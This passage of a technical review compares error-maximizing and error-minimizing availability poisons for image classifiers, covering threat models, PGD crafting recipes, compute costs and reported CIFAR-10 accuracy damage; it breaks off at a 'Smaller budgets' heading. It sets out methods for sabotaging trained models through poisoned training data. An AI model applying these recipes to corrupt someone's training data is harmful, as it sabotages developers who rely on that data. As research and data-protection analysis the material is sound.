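# Error-maximizing and error-minimizing data poisons compared

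## What the two poisons are and how they are scored

An availability poison is a small change to a machine-learning model's training data, meant to make the trained model perform badly on all ordinary inputs. The name comes from computer security, where an availability attack stops people from using a system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates these poisons from targeted poisons, which make a model misclassify a few chosen inputs, and from backdoors, which let an attacker trigger the misbehaviour at will. The oldest poisoning attack it lists dates from 2006 and misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms.

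The change to an image classifier's training data is faint noise added to the images. A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog", but its pixel values are slightly different. This is called clean-label poisoning. Experts can't catch it by checking the labels, because the labels are correct.

Researchers have two main ways of computing the noise from a network's loss, a number that training reduces and that rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. Error-maximizing noise raises the loss on the training images, while error-minimizing noise lowers it. Oddly, both ruin the victim's model, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) start from this puzzle in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*.

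### The poisoner and the victim

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoner who can alter the training images but does not know the victim's network architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim collects the images and trains a new network on them from scratch. The poisoner therefore has to compute the noise on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that the effect carries over to the victim's. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced error-minimizing noise, adds the restriction that the poisoner cannot revise the images once they are public. The victim, however, can keep trying new architectures and preprocessing steps for years.

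In most experiments the poisoner controls every image in the training set. Early attacks on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, often changed only a small part of the data, but Fowl and colleagues observe that recent attacks on deep networks alter all of it. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) confirms that the poisons usually need the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues instead assume that data owners can poison only their own share, which is the realistic case for anyone but a large platform.

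Most authors present the poisoner as a victim of data misuse. Yu and colleagues cite a private company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face recognition. Huang and colleagues describe a person who poisons their selfies before uploading them. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social-media companies could poison users' photos before displaying them, which would protect users' privacy and preserve the companies' competitive advantage over scrapers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, add the lawsuits that artists and picture agencies have brought against AI developers, and argue that litigation comes after the misuse, whereas an owner can apply noise beforehand. They also find little evidence for any of these protections outside controlled benchmarks, so the protective use remains mostly a proposal.

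A saboteur could use the same noise. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) write from the perspective of companies that scrape training data from strangers. They cite an accusation that the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab had poisoned its competitors' products, which the company denied, and a survey of 28 organizations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. According to NIST, an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The sabotage scenario therefore does not fit well with experiments in which the poisoner changes the whole training set.

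### The goal, and why nobody solves it directly

What the poisoner wants is a problem with two levels. Write F for the network, θ for its weights, L for the loss and D for the distribution of clean images. Let δᵢ be the noise on training image xᵢ, whose label is yᵢ. The poisoner then has to

maximize over δ: the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) for clean (x, y) from D,

where θ(δ) minimizes over θ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

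In the lower line, the victim fits the noisy images as well as possible. The poisoner's goal, in the upper line, is for the resulting weights to do as badly as possible on clean images. Each candidate δ has its own weights θ(δ), so judging one candidate requires training one network.

With simple models, the lower problem has an exact solution. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites 2012 work in which Biggio and colleagues significantly disrupted a support vector machine by optimizing a single training point. Deep networks have no such exact solution. Fowl and colleagues explain that a poisoner would have to unroll the victim's entire training run and backpropagate through it for every gradient step on the noise. Approximations exist, but they take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues published one in 2019 that alternates between partly training a stand-in for the victim and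 updating a second network that generates the noise. When Tao and colleagues timed it on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark, it took 7,412 minutes, a little over five days.

### Two substitutes for the goal

An error-maximizing poison avoids the nested optimization by keeping the surrogate network fixed. The poisoner trains a network on clean data, freezes it, and looks for noise that makes it misclassify each training image. The result is an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change that flips a trained network's answer. Adversarial examples had long been known as a threat to trained models, but Fowl and colleagues used them as training data, with their original labels. In the untargeted version, the noise only pushes an image away from its true class. In the class-targeted version, the noise pushes every image of one class towards another chosen class, such as all dogs towards "cat". A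 network trained on these images is then meant to learn that cat-like features mean "dog".

An error-minimizing poison relies on the opposite intuition. A network learns by correcting its errors, so if the noise already brings the loss on an image close to zero, the network has little left to correct. Huang and colleagues therefore search for noise that makes the training images as easy as possible. They train the surrogate on the noisy images while they optimize the noise, rather than freezing the surrogate. Training and noise optimization both reduce the same loss, which gives a "min-min" problem. If the poison works, the victim's network learns a link between noise and label and little about what the pictures show.

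These two recipes differ in whether the perturbation raises or lowers the surrogate's loss, and in whether the surrogate keeps learning. Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbation falls between them, because it lowers the loss of a frozen network trained on clean images. Experiments that include it give some indication of which difference matters.

Both objectives use only a surrogate's loss on perturbed training images, not the victim's loss on clean images, which was the focus of the original problem. A very high or very low surrogate loss does not by itself guarantee that a victim will perform badly on clean images, so testing a poison requires training a victim on it.

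### How much noise, and in what form

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual perturbation budget, ε = 8/255, allows each value to change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues call noise of this size imperceptible, based on earlier adversarial research, and Fowl and colleagues adopt the budget as standard practice. A careful viewer may still notice the noise, since Fowl and colleagues describe even half that budget, 4/255, as "almost imperceptible" on ImageNet photographs. Tao and colleagues instead limited the overall Euclidean length of the noise to 0.5 in their baseline CIFAR-10 experiments, so accuracies from those runs are not directly comparable with accuracies at 8/255.

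To find good noise inside the budget, poisoners in both families use projected gradient descent (PGD). One step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign of that change, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α, and clips whatever has gone over the budget:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ − α · sign(∇L(f(x′ₜ), y)) ),

where x′ₜ is the image after t steps, f the surrogate and Π the clipping. With the minus sign the loss falls, and the noise is error-minimizing. A plus sign gives the untargeted error-maximizing kind. The number of steps matters more than one might guess. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that adversarial examples from 20 steps fail as poisons while those from 250 steps succeed. That is a likely reason why Huang and colleagues, who used 20, dismissed error-maximizing noise with a separate pattern for each image in the same year that Fowl and colleagues,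 with 250, made it work.

Sample-wise noise has a separate pattern for each image, which means 50,000 patterns on CIFAR-10. Class-wise noise gives all images of a class the same pattern, so ten are enough. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) judge that error-maximizing noise is typically more effective sample-wise, and that error-minimizing noise often protects better than error-maximizing noise when both are class-wise. Yu and colleagues warn that one leaked image could let a victim strip a class-wise pattern from every image that carries it. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise, applied class-wise, keeps a network from learning much that is useful in the later stages of training. So the success of a class-wise poison is rather weak evidence about the method that produced it, and sample-wise results are the better test of the two objectives.

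### Reading the score

The score is clean test accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the victim's network classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison. Most published figures come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18, a common image network of modest size, reaches 94.56% after training on clean images and 90.52% after training on images with random noise at a budget of 8/255. Noise of that size therefore does little harm unless someone has designed it.

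ImageNet is a harder test. It has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the same network's clean accuracy on it is 66.56%. Huang and colleagues used only the first hundred classes, so their ImageNet figures can't be compared directly with those of Fowl and colleagues. Both groups also tested on WebFace, a set of face photographs in which each class is a person. The poisoner protects 50 people and leaves another 10,525 clean, and the score is how often the network recognizes the protected people.

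Guessing at random gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the full ImageNet. Huang and colleagues aim for that level, since a model that can only guess has learned nothing useful. But Fowl and colleagues report victim models that score below chance, which a network can do consistently only if it has learned to associate features with the wrong classes.

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues define the ideal formally. With probability at least 1 − α, the victim's accuracy should be at most τ, and the poisoner wants both α and τ to be as small as possible for every training algorithm. Since nobody can test every algorithm, a published score applies only to the networks and training recipes tested, and another recipe may recover much of the lost accuracy.

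The recipe that comes up most often is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on each image as it stands. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within a radius ε of each image:

minimize over θ: the average of max L(F(x′; θ), y), the maximum running over all x′ within ε of x.

In practice, a victim using adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights at every step and trains on the results with the correct labels. This takes far more computation than standard training and usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat, as NIST notes. It is easy to confuse with training on an error-maximizing poison, since both feed adversarial examples to a network. Fowl and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps recomputing the perturbations, which makes the network insensitive to small changes, whereas a poisoned dataset holds one fixed perturbation per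 image, which the network learns to fit.

### One method, many names

The vocabulary has never settled, and the same few methods appear under a long list of labels.

| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Availability poison | availability attack, indiscriminate poisoning, delusive attack, unlearnable data, unlearnability |
| Error-maximizing poison | adversarial poisoning, AP, AdvPoison, E-Max; TAP and P1 for class-targeted versions |
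| Error-minimizing poison | error-minimizing noise, unlearnable examples, EM, E-Min, UE, loss minimization |
| Hypocritical perturbation | P2 |

"Unlearnable examples" is the most confusing term because its meaning varies between papers. Huang and colleagues coined it for images with error-minimizing noise, but Zhang and colleagues use it for both kinds of poison in their survey of protective attacks. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) uses EM for the original error-minimizing method and REM for a later "robust" variant meant to withstand adversarial training. TAP stands for Targeted Adversarial Poisoning (*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). "Targeted" refers to the wrong class that the noise pushes each image towards, but the poison still reduces accuracy across all classes.

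Papers also use the word "defender" differently. For Huang and colleagues it means the data owner who adds the noise, and for Tao and colleagues it means the person who trains on the noisy data and wants a working model. The definition of the error-maximizing family varies too. In *SoK*, the surrogate keeps learning from the perturbed images while the noise raises its loss, whereas Fowl and colleagues solve a different problem, in which the network is frozen.

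## How each poison is made and what it costs

Both methods spend most of their computing time running images through the surrogate, computing the loss, and working backwards to find how each pixel affects it. They differ in where the surrogate comes from, whether its weights keep changing, and how often each image goes through it.

### Making error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues start with a ResNet-18 whose weights are random. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, they repeat this loop:

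1. Add the current noise to the training images and train the surrogate on ten mini-batches of them. (A mini-batch is the small group of images behind a single weight update.)
2. Hold the weights still and go through all the images. On each one, take 20 PGD steps that lower the loss for the correct label, clipping the noise to the budget.
3. Measure how many of the perturbed images the surrogate misclassifies. If the error is 1% or more, go back to step 1.

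Each PGD step moves a pixel by a tenth of the budget, so 20 steps can carry it from one edge of the allowed range to the other. The noise also builds up because each round starts from the previous round's noise.

At a common batch size of 128, ten mini-batches cover only 1,280 of the 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues write that the surrogate's training must stay limited for the noise to be effective. This is likely because a surrogate trained for longer would learn to recognize the pictures, so the loss would fall anyway and PGD would have little left to reduce. Harder datasets get more training per round, with 20 mini-batches for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and 100 mini-batches for the ImageNet subset.

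The stopping rule is easier to satisfy than it looks because the error is measured on the same surrogate that PGD has just fitted the noise to. A low error there doesn't guarantee that the noise will have the same effect on a victim's network.

For class-wise noise, the loop keeps one pattern per class and updates it with a single PGD step on each image of that class in turn, since several steps on the same image would fit the pattern to that image. Huang and colleagues compute the patterns from only 20% of the training images, stop once the error drops below 10%, and then add each pattern to all the images of its class.

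On ImageNet, they doubled the usual noise budget to 16/255 and, to save time, used only a fifth of the images in their hundred classes for the sample-wise experiments. They also tried replacing PGD with an optimizer that penalizes the length of the noise instead of clipping it. With 200 steps per round, the resulting poison was only slightly weaker.

### Making error-maximizing noise

Fowl and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on the clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the whole training set. They then freeze its weights, written θ*, and take 250 PGD steps on each image. The untargeted poison solves

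maximize over δ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ),

and the class-targeted poison solves

minimize over δ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)),

where g reassigns the labels so that no class keeps its own. On CIFAR-10, g moves each label three places along the list of classes. Cats go towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck", while the images keep their true labels in the published dataset. The class-targeted poison therefore lowers a loss, just as error-minimizing noise does, but it is the loss for a wrong label.

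During these steps, Fowl and colleagues apply random differentiable image transformations, a technique they borrow from earlier work on poisoning. They can also run PGD several times from different starting points, which they call restarts.

With θ* fixed, each term of the sum involves only one image, so the poisoner can solve the terms separately and in any order. On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues processed the images in batches of 25,000 because memory was limited, and they note that this did not affect the noise. They also downloaded a pretrained ResNet-18 for ImageNet instead of training one themselves.

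This recipe runs for a fixed number of steps, so a poisoner knows in advance how much computation it will take, whereas the error-minimizing loop runs until the error is low enough. But the untargeted version can require extra computation to get a strong poison. Fowl and colleagues found that some untargeted poisons were much weaker than others, depending on the starting noise, and they report results for one of their better ones. A poisoner who wanted to choose the same way would have to train a victim model on each candidate.

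### A two-pixel example

A logistic classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one weight per pixel and two classes, +1 and −1, and its loss on an image x with label y is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Suppose the image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), the label is y = +1, the weights are w = (2, −1) and the budget is ε = 0.1. The score w·x is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.474.

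The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is −y·s·w, where s is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Here s is 0.378, so the gradient is (−0.755, +0.378). PGD keeps only the signs, so the poisoner raises the loss by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second, and lowers it by doing the reverse.

| Noise | Values | Perturbed image | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
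| None | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Error-maximizing | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Error-minimizing | (+0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.371 |

On a fixed linear surrogate, the general formula is −εy·sign(w) for error-maximizing noise and +εy·sign(w) for error-minimizing noise, so the two are exact negatives of each other. Neither formula depends on the pixel values of x, so every image with the same label gets the same pattern, and sample-wise noise becomes class-wise noise. The signs flip for the label −1, which makes the error-maximizing pattern for one class the error-minimizing pattern for the other. Two poisoners with opposite objectives would therefore produce the same two patterns but assign them to opposite classes.

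This symmetry doesn't hold for deep networks. Their gradient differs from image to image, so each image gets its own pattern, and it changes as the image is perturbed, so PGD takes many small steps. With ten classes, there are also nine wrong classes for each image, so pushing an image away from "dog" isn't the same as pushing it towards "cat". In practice, the two families also use different surrogates. Error-maximizing poisons use a fully trained network, while error-minimizing poisons use one that has barely been trained.

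Suppose the surrogate in the example now takes one training step on the error-minimizing image, with learning rate η. Gradient descent adds η·s·y·(x + δ) to the weights. The noise contributes η·s·ε·sign(w), which pushes each weight further from zero. With η = 1 and s now at 0.310, that contribution is (+0.031, −0.031). Together with the picture's contribution, it changes w to (2.19, −0.88) and lowers the loss again, from 0.371 to 0.324. The noise and the surrogate reinforce each other from round to round. Error-maximizing noise has no such feedback, because its surrogate never sees the noise during training.

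### Measured times

Yu and colleagues timed both methods on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, using the settings from the original papers. On CIFAR-10, error-minimizing noise took about 3,500 seconds and error-maximizing noise about 4,100. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they took about 2,700 and 3,300 seconds. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, error-minimizing noise took over 28,000 seconds and error-maximizing noise over 30,000, or roughly eight hours each. The difference of around 20% on the small datasets gives little reason to prefer one family over the other.

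The inventors report very different figures. Huang and colleagues estimate that generating sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10 takes roughly 60% of the compute of one standard training run, and class-wise noise 10%. They conclude that protecting the data takes far less compute than training a model on it. Fowl and colleagues report that a typical CIFAR-10 experiment, including training the surrogate, takes about six hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. This is about 24 GPU-hours, roughly 21 times what Yu and colleagues measured on a different card. Fowl and colleagues add that using a pretrained surrogate and a single restart would make the process about eight times faster.

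More recent measurements also conflict. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that, with each method's official code on an RTX A6000 card, error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 takes 1,650 seconds to generate and class-targeted error-maximizing noise takes 40,140 seconds, about 24 times as long. Yu and colleagues found the two times nearly equal.

### Counting the passes

One can check these claims by counting how often each recipe sends the dataset through the surrogate. Call one forward and backward pass for every training image a sweep. An epoch of ordinary training is one sweep, and so is one PGD step on every image. (A PGD step can be up to about a third cheaper, because it doesn't need gradients for the weights.)

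Error-maximizing noise with a single restart takes 40 sweeps to train the surrogate and 250 to compute the noise, 290 in all. Error-minimizing noise takes 20 sweeps per round, plus the ten mini-batches, which add very little. Huang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, so 60% of a training run is 36 sweeps, enough for one full round and most of a second. If the 60% figure is right, error-maximizing noise should take about eight times as long as error-minimizing noise, but Yu and colleagues measured a ratio of less than 1.2.

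If the 4,100 seconds in their test covered 290 sweeps, each sweep took about 14 seconds. At that speed, the 3,500 seconds for error-minimizing noise would cover nearly 250 sweeps, or about twelve rounds, and a 60-epoch training run would take about 850 seconds. The noise would then have taken as long as four training runs to make, rather than 0.6 of one. Huang and colleagues do not report how many rounds their loop needed, so the sevenfold discrepancy remains unexplained. Their figure for class-wise noise is easier to believe, because each round takes a single step on a fifth of the images, or 0.2 sweeps. At that rate, 10% of a training run would allow up to thirty rounds.

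Restarts probably explain much of the disagreement about how long error-maximizing noise takes to generate. With eight restarts, the recipe takes 40 + 8 × 250 = 2,040 sweeps, against 250 with a pretrained surrogate and one restart. That ratio of 8.2 is very close to the saving Fowl and colleagues describe, although they do not give their usual number of restarts. Eight restarts would also account for most of the tenfold gap between the 40,140 seconds reported in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* and the 4,100 seconds reported by Yu and colleagues. Hardware can't be the cause, since error-minimizing noise took less than half as long on the newer card.

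The relative amount of compute the two families need depends mainly on the number of restarts and rounds, so a claim that one needs less means little without those numbers. With one restart and a pretrained network, they probably need similar amounts.

### What the poisoner needs to have

The two methods differ more clearly in the data they require than in their running times. Fowl and colleagues object that the error-minimizing method needs the entire training set at once, while a social-media company receives its pictures one after another. This is true for sample-wise noise, because the surrogate learns from the noise on all the images, so the noise on each image depends on the rest. Error-maximizing noise depends only on the image, its label and the frozen network, so a company could process each photo as it arrives. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured, a CIFAR-10 image takes less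 than a tenth of a second.

The objection has less force against class-wise noise, because once the patterns exist, adding one to a new photo takes no optimization. Huang and colleagues, who assume the poisoner controls only part of the victim's data, also suggest computing the noise on another dataset. The poisoner then has to match the classes by hand. To poison CIFAR-10 with patterns computed on ImageNet, they used the pattern for "Siamese cat" on the cats and, for lack of a closer class, the pattern for "ox" on the deer. For their face experiment, they used pictures of 100 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, to make noise for 50 people from WebFace. Yu and colleagues consider this need for auxiliary data a disadvantage of the method.

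Error-minimizing noise can be made without starting from a trained network, but error-maximizing noise requires one, which Fowl and colleagues name as the first limitation of their method. This is a small obstacle for a company that owns the clean pictures, or for anyone whose images fit the categories of a public model, but a serious one for a private person. In their own face experiment, they used a network pretrained on WebFace, the same collection the protected people come from, and few people who want to protect their selfies have anything comparable. Fowl and colleagues expect the limitation could be overcome, since adversarial examples often work on networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on other data.

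Both recipes also assume that the poisoner knows which label the victim will use. The class-targeted version needs all poisoners to agree on a permutation of the labels as well. If half the dog owners push their pictures towards "cat" and the other half towards "horse", they are not making the poison that Fowl and colleagues tested. A platform can set the permutation with one line of code, but independent uploaders would have to coordinate.

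### Later methods, slower and faster

Much of the later work on error-minimizing noise has increased the compute needed to make it. REM, the robust variant that Fu and colleagues published in 2022, is designed to work against a victim who uses adversarial training. It trains the surrogate adversarially and runs a PGD attack on the noisy image before each update of the noise, to optimize the noise to work even under the worst perturbation. This attack runs inside the PGD loop that optimizes the noise, so the step counts of the two loops multiply.

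*Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that REM took 22 hours on CIFAR-10 and examines which steps took the most time. Generation took 15 hours with adversarial perturbations only in the noise updates, and 6 hours with them only in the surrogate's training. The paper's own method, SEM, keeps the adversarial training of the surrogate but updates the noise against random perturbations, which take almost no time to draw. SEM also takes 6 hours, a speed-up over REM that Liu and colleagues put at 3.91 times, and it produces a stronger poison. That is still about six times as long as Yu and colleagues measured for the original error-minimizing noise.

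Other researchers have removed the deep surrogate altogether. The times below, which *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports for CIFAR-10, all come from the same hardware.

| Method | What it computes the noise with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| REM | deep network under adversarial training | 15.1 hours |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | frozen deep network trained on clean images | 11.2 hours |
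| SEP | several saved stages of a network's training on clean images | 7.4 hours |
| AR | a random process in which each pixel depends on its neighbours | 4.2 hours |
| Error-minimizing | deep network trained alongside the noise | 27.5 minutes |
| PIL | linear classifier | 41 seconds |
| CUDA, clipped to 8/255 | random filters, one per class | 9 seconds |
| Synthetic noise | random numbers | 2.5 seconds |

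*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* introduces PIL, which trains a linear classifier on the clean images for 30 iterations, freezes it, and takes 30 signed-gradient steps on the noise. The loss has two terms. The first, weighted 0.9, is lower when the classifier assigns the noise alone to the image's own class. The second, weighted 0.1, is lower when the classifier is undecided about the published image, which is the original minus the noise. In the two-pixel example, the classifier assigns the noise (+0.1, −0.1) to class +1, and subtracting it from the original gives (0.4, 0.6), the error-maximizing image. A method whose loss looks like error minimization can therefore produce the same image as error maximization, at least when the surrogate is linear.

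Yu and colleagues generate synthetic noise from only the labels and the size of the images, without using a network. For each class, they pick one corner of a high-dimensional cube and draw random points around it, one per image. They then enlarge each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and scale the result down until it is faint. This takes seconds on one processor core. They limit the overall length of the noise rather than its size at each pixel, so the limit is not quite the same as for the two main families.

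Yu and colleagues explain the difference in speed by comparing operation counts. For a dataset of n images with d pixel values each, and a surrogate with L layers of width w, both main recipes need on the order of n·T·L·(dw + w²) operations, where T is the number of iterations. Synthetic noise with patches p pixels wide needs on the order of n·d/p², which doesn't depend on the number of iterations or the size of the network.

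Poisons made without a surrogate are not always fast to make or strong. AR uses no surrogate but still takes over four hours to generate. CUDA is fast, but its original version changes pixels by about 22/255 on average, and it loses most of its effect when the noise is kept within the usual budget. Synthetic noise and PIL remain strong under ordinary training and take a tiny fraction of the time that either main family does, which makes them useful evidence about why poisons work.

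## Damage at equal perturbation budgets

Two papers from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about which poison is stronger. In January, Huang and colleagues added each kind of noise to all of CIFAR-10, with a separate pattern for every image and a budget of 8/255. Error-minimizing noise cut a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. Error-maximizing noise didn't stop the network from learning, and they called error-minimizing noise the only effective sample-wise kind. Five months later, Fowl and colleagues reported a similar accuracy for error-minimizing noise, 19.85%, but 6.25% for error-maximizing noise with the same budget and architecture.

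Error-minimizing noise is based on the intuition that a network learns mainly from the images it gets wrong. If the 6.25% figure is sound, that intuition is mistaken or at least incomplete.

### Steps and starting points

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the number of PGD steps, 20 against 250. Fowl and colleagues also tried shorter attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. These are the results for a ResNet-18 victim:

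| Attack used to make the poison | Steps | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 76.35% |
| PGD | 50 | 16.53% |
| PGD | 100 | 9.87% |
| PGD | 250 | 6.25% |

The error-maximizing poison is weak with one step, but with 50 steps it is stronger than error-minimizing noise, for which the reported figure is 19.85%. The change happens somewhere between 1 and 50 steps, so 20 steps could fall on either side of it.

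No published table seems to isolate the 20-step case. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest evidence, using class-targeted poisons made with ten steps. Ordinary PGD left the victim model with 61.84% accuracy. A variant with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduced accuracy to 25.27%. The two poisons came from different surrogates (a ResNet-50 for PGD and a ResNet-18 for the momentum variant), so momentum may not explain the whole difference. Still, ten steps were enough to do serious damage in one of the two cases.

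A rough interpolation gives a similar impression. If accuracy falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, from 61.84% at ten steps to 16.53% at 50, a 20-step poison should leave the victim at about 42%. This estimate mixes two groups' recipes, so it could easily be off by 20 points. But a victim at 42% has lost half its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' description of the network as robust to the noise. The step count probably explains much of the contradiction, but perhaps not all of it.

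Luck may explain some of the rest. The strength of an untargeted poison depends on its starting noise, and the 6.25% comes from one of the stronger poisons, while Huang and colleagues may have happened to generate a weak one. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the starting noise largely determines which wrong class each image moves towards. If most images end up in the same few classes, the added features don't help distinguish the training classes, so the victim model doesn't learn them.

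The choice of loss matters too. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the true class's score with those of the wrong classes, the victim's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 48.40%. With a loss that distorts the surrogate's internal features, it was 83.26%. Other choices hardly mattered. With a different optimizer, the victim's accuracy was 6.17% with random image transformations during crafting and 6.96% without them.

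An attack that fools a trained network doesn't necessarily make a good poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give an extreme example, an attack that recolours and warps the image as well as adding noise to it. The altered images fooled four other networks 91% of the time on average, yet a victim trained on them still reached 80% accuracy. The attack made a far weaker poison than PGD, even though it wasn't confined to the 8/255 budget as PGD was.

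*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) repeats the 2021 negative result, but it cites the two 2021 papers rather than reporting a new test, so it adds no evidence about what happens at 20 steps.

### Numbers carried from paper to paper

The 6.25% and 19.85% may not be directly comparable, because the two papers trained their CIFAR-10 victims differently. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, while Fowl and colleagues trained for 100 with a different learning-rate schedule. The error-minimizing score is nearly the same in both papers, which suggests either that the extra epochs make little difference to this poison or that Fowl and colleagues took the number from the earlier work. They did reuse at least some published figures, since their face-recognition baselines are identical to those of Huang and colleagues.

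Selecting a good untargeted poison does not matter much, at least on CIFAR-10. The class-targeted version, which Fowl and colleagues consider more stable, scores 7.25%, only one point worse than the untargeted poison's 6.25%. The ±0.17 margin they report for the 6.25% probably reflects repeated training runs on one poison. If so, it leaves out the variation between poisons, which they describe as large.

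The 6.25% has since become the standard figure for the whole error-maximizing family. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute it to the class-targeted poison, but in the original tables it belongs to the untargeted one. They made their own class-targeted poison with the published code and got 8.15%, which they call slightly less effective than the original. The correct figure for the original class-targeted poison is 7.25%, so the difference is only 0.9 percentage points.

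Their reproduction of error-minimizing noise was much further off. Using Huang and colleagues' code, they got 32.83% rather than 19.93%. The surrogate may explain the difference. According to their paper, they crafted all but two of their poisons on a ResNet-18 that had already trained on clean images for 40 epochs. If the error-minimizing poisons were among these, they didn't follow the original method, in which the surrogate starts from random weights and learns alongside the noise. The result would be closer to a hypocritical perturbation.

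### Both poisons in one pipeline

A fairer test trains the victims on both poisons with the same code, schedule and augmentation. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) did this in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, which introduced AR, the poison made from a random process. They limited the Euclidean length of the noise to 1 instead of limiting each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every one by the full 8/255 would produce noise of length 1.74. A length of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 4.6/255. This budget is smaller than the usual one but the same for both families.

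*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* provides a more recent comparison at 8/255, with 100 epochs of training. The table below shows these results beside the earlier ones, all as final accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Budget | Error-maximizing | Error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | 8/255 | 6.25% (untargeted) | 19.85% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, on early stopping | 8/255 | 8.15% (class-targeted) | 32.83% |
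| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, on AR | length 1 | 16.84% (untargeted) | 26.94% |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, with flips and crops | 8/255 | 19.11% (class-targeted) | 24.82% |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, no augmentation | 8/255 | 35.90% (class-targeted) | 21.43% |

The error-maximizing poison does more damage in the first four rows, by 6 to 25 points. Its ranking is fairly consistent under ordinary training, but the size of its lead varies. Results for the same nominal poison also differ widely between papers. Class-targeted noise at 8/255 scores 7.25% in the original paper and 19.11% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a difference about as large as the lead that Fowl and colleagues reported over error-minimizing noise.

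The ranking reverses in the last row, where the victim trains without random flips and crops. Most papers treat these augmentations as part of standard training. A network trained on clean images reaches 91.45% accuracy with them and 83.93% without. Measured against these baselines, the accuracy lost to the error-maximizing poison falls by a third, from 72 points to 48, while the loss from the error-minimizing poison shrinks by only about 4 points. It isn't clear why such a mild change in training matters so much.

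The reversal may explain a puzzling ranking in a recent review. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) examines NTGA, a poison computed with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. The review concludes that error-minimizing noise outperforms NTGA, while NTGA can "challenge" error-maximizing noise, which implies that error-minimizing noise is the strongest of the three. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* finds the same order without augmentation, where NTGA scores 27.60%. With flips and crops, NTGA scores 30.22% and is the weakest of the three.

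The damage also depends on the victim's optimizer. For the AR paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on each poison with nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Accuracy averaged 16.6% with error-maximizing noise (standard deviation 2.8 points) and 22.96% with error-minimizing noise (standard deviation 7.16). The gap between the averages is about 6 points, compared with 10 in the table above. It is smaller than the standard deviation for error-minimizing noise, so some victims may well have been less accurate with that noise than others were with error-maximizing noise.

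The same paper has results on three other datasets, but an error in one table makes them hard to use. The table reverses the CIFAR-10 figures given in the text and two other tables, listing 26.94% for error-maximizing noise and 16.84% for error-minimizing noise. For CIFAR-100, it lists accuracy of 4.87% under error-maximizing noise and 74.58% under error-minimizing noise, the latter close to the clean score of 75.30%. The table doesn't show whether only the CIFAR-10 entries are swapped, in which case error-minimizing noise failed on CIFAR-100, or the row labels are swapped, in which case error-maximizing noise failed.

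### Smaller budgets

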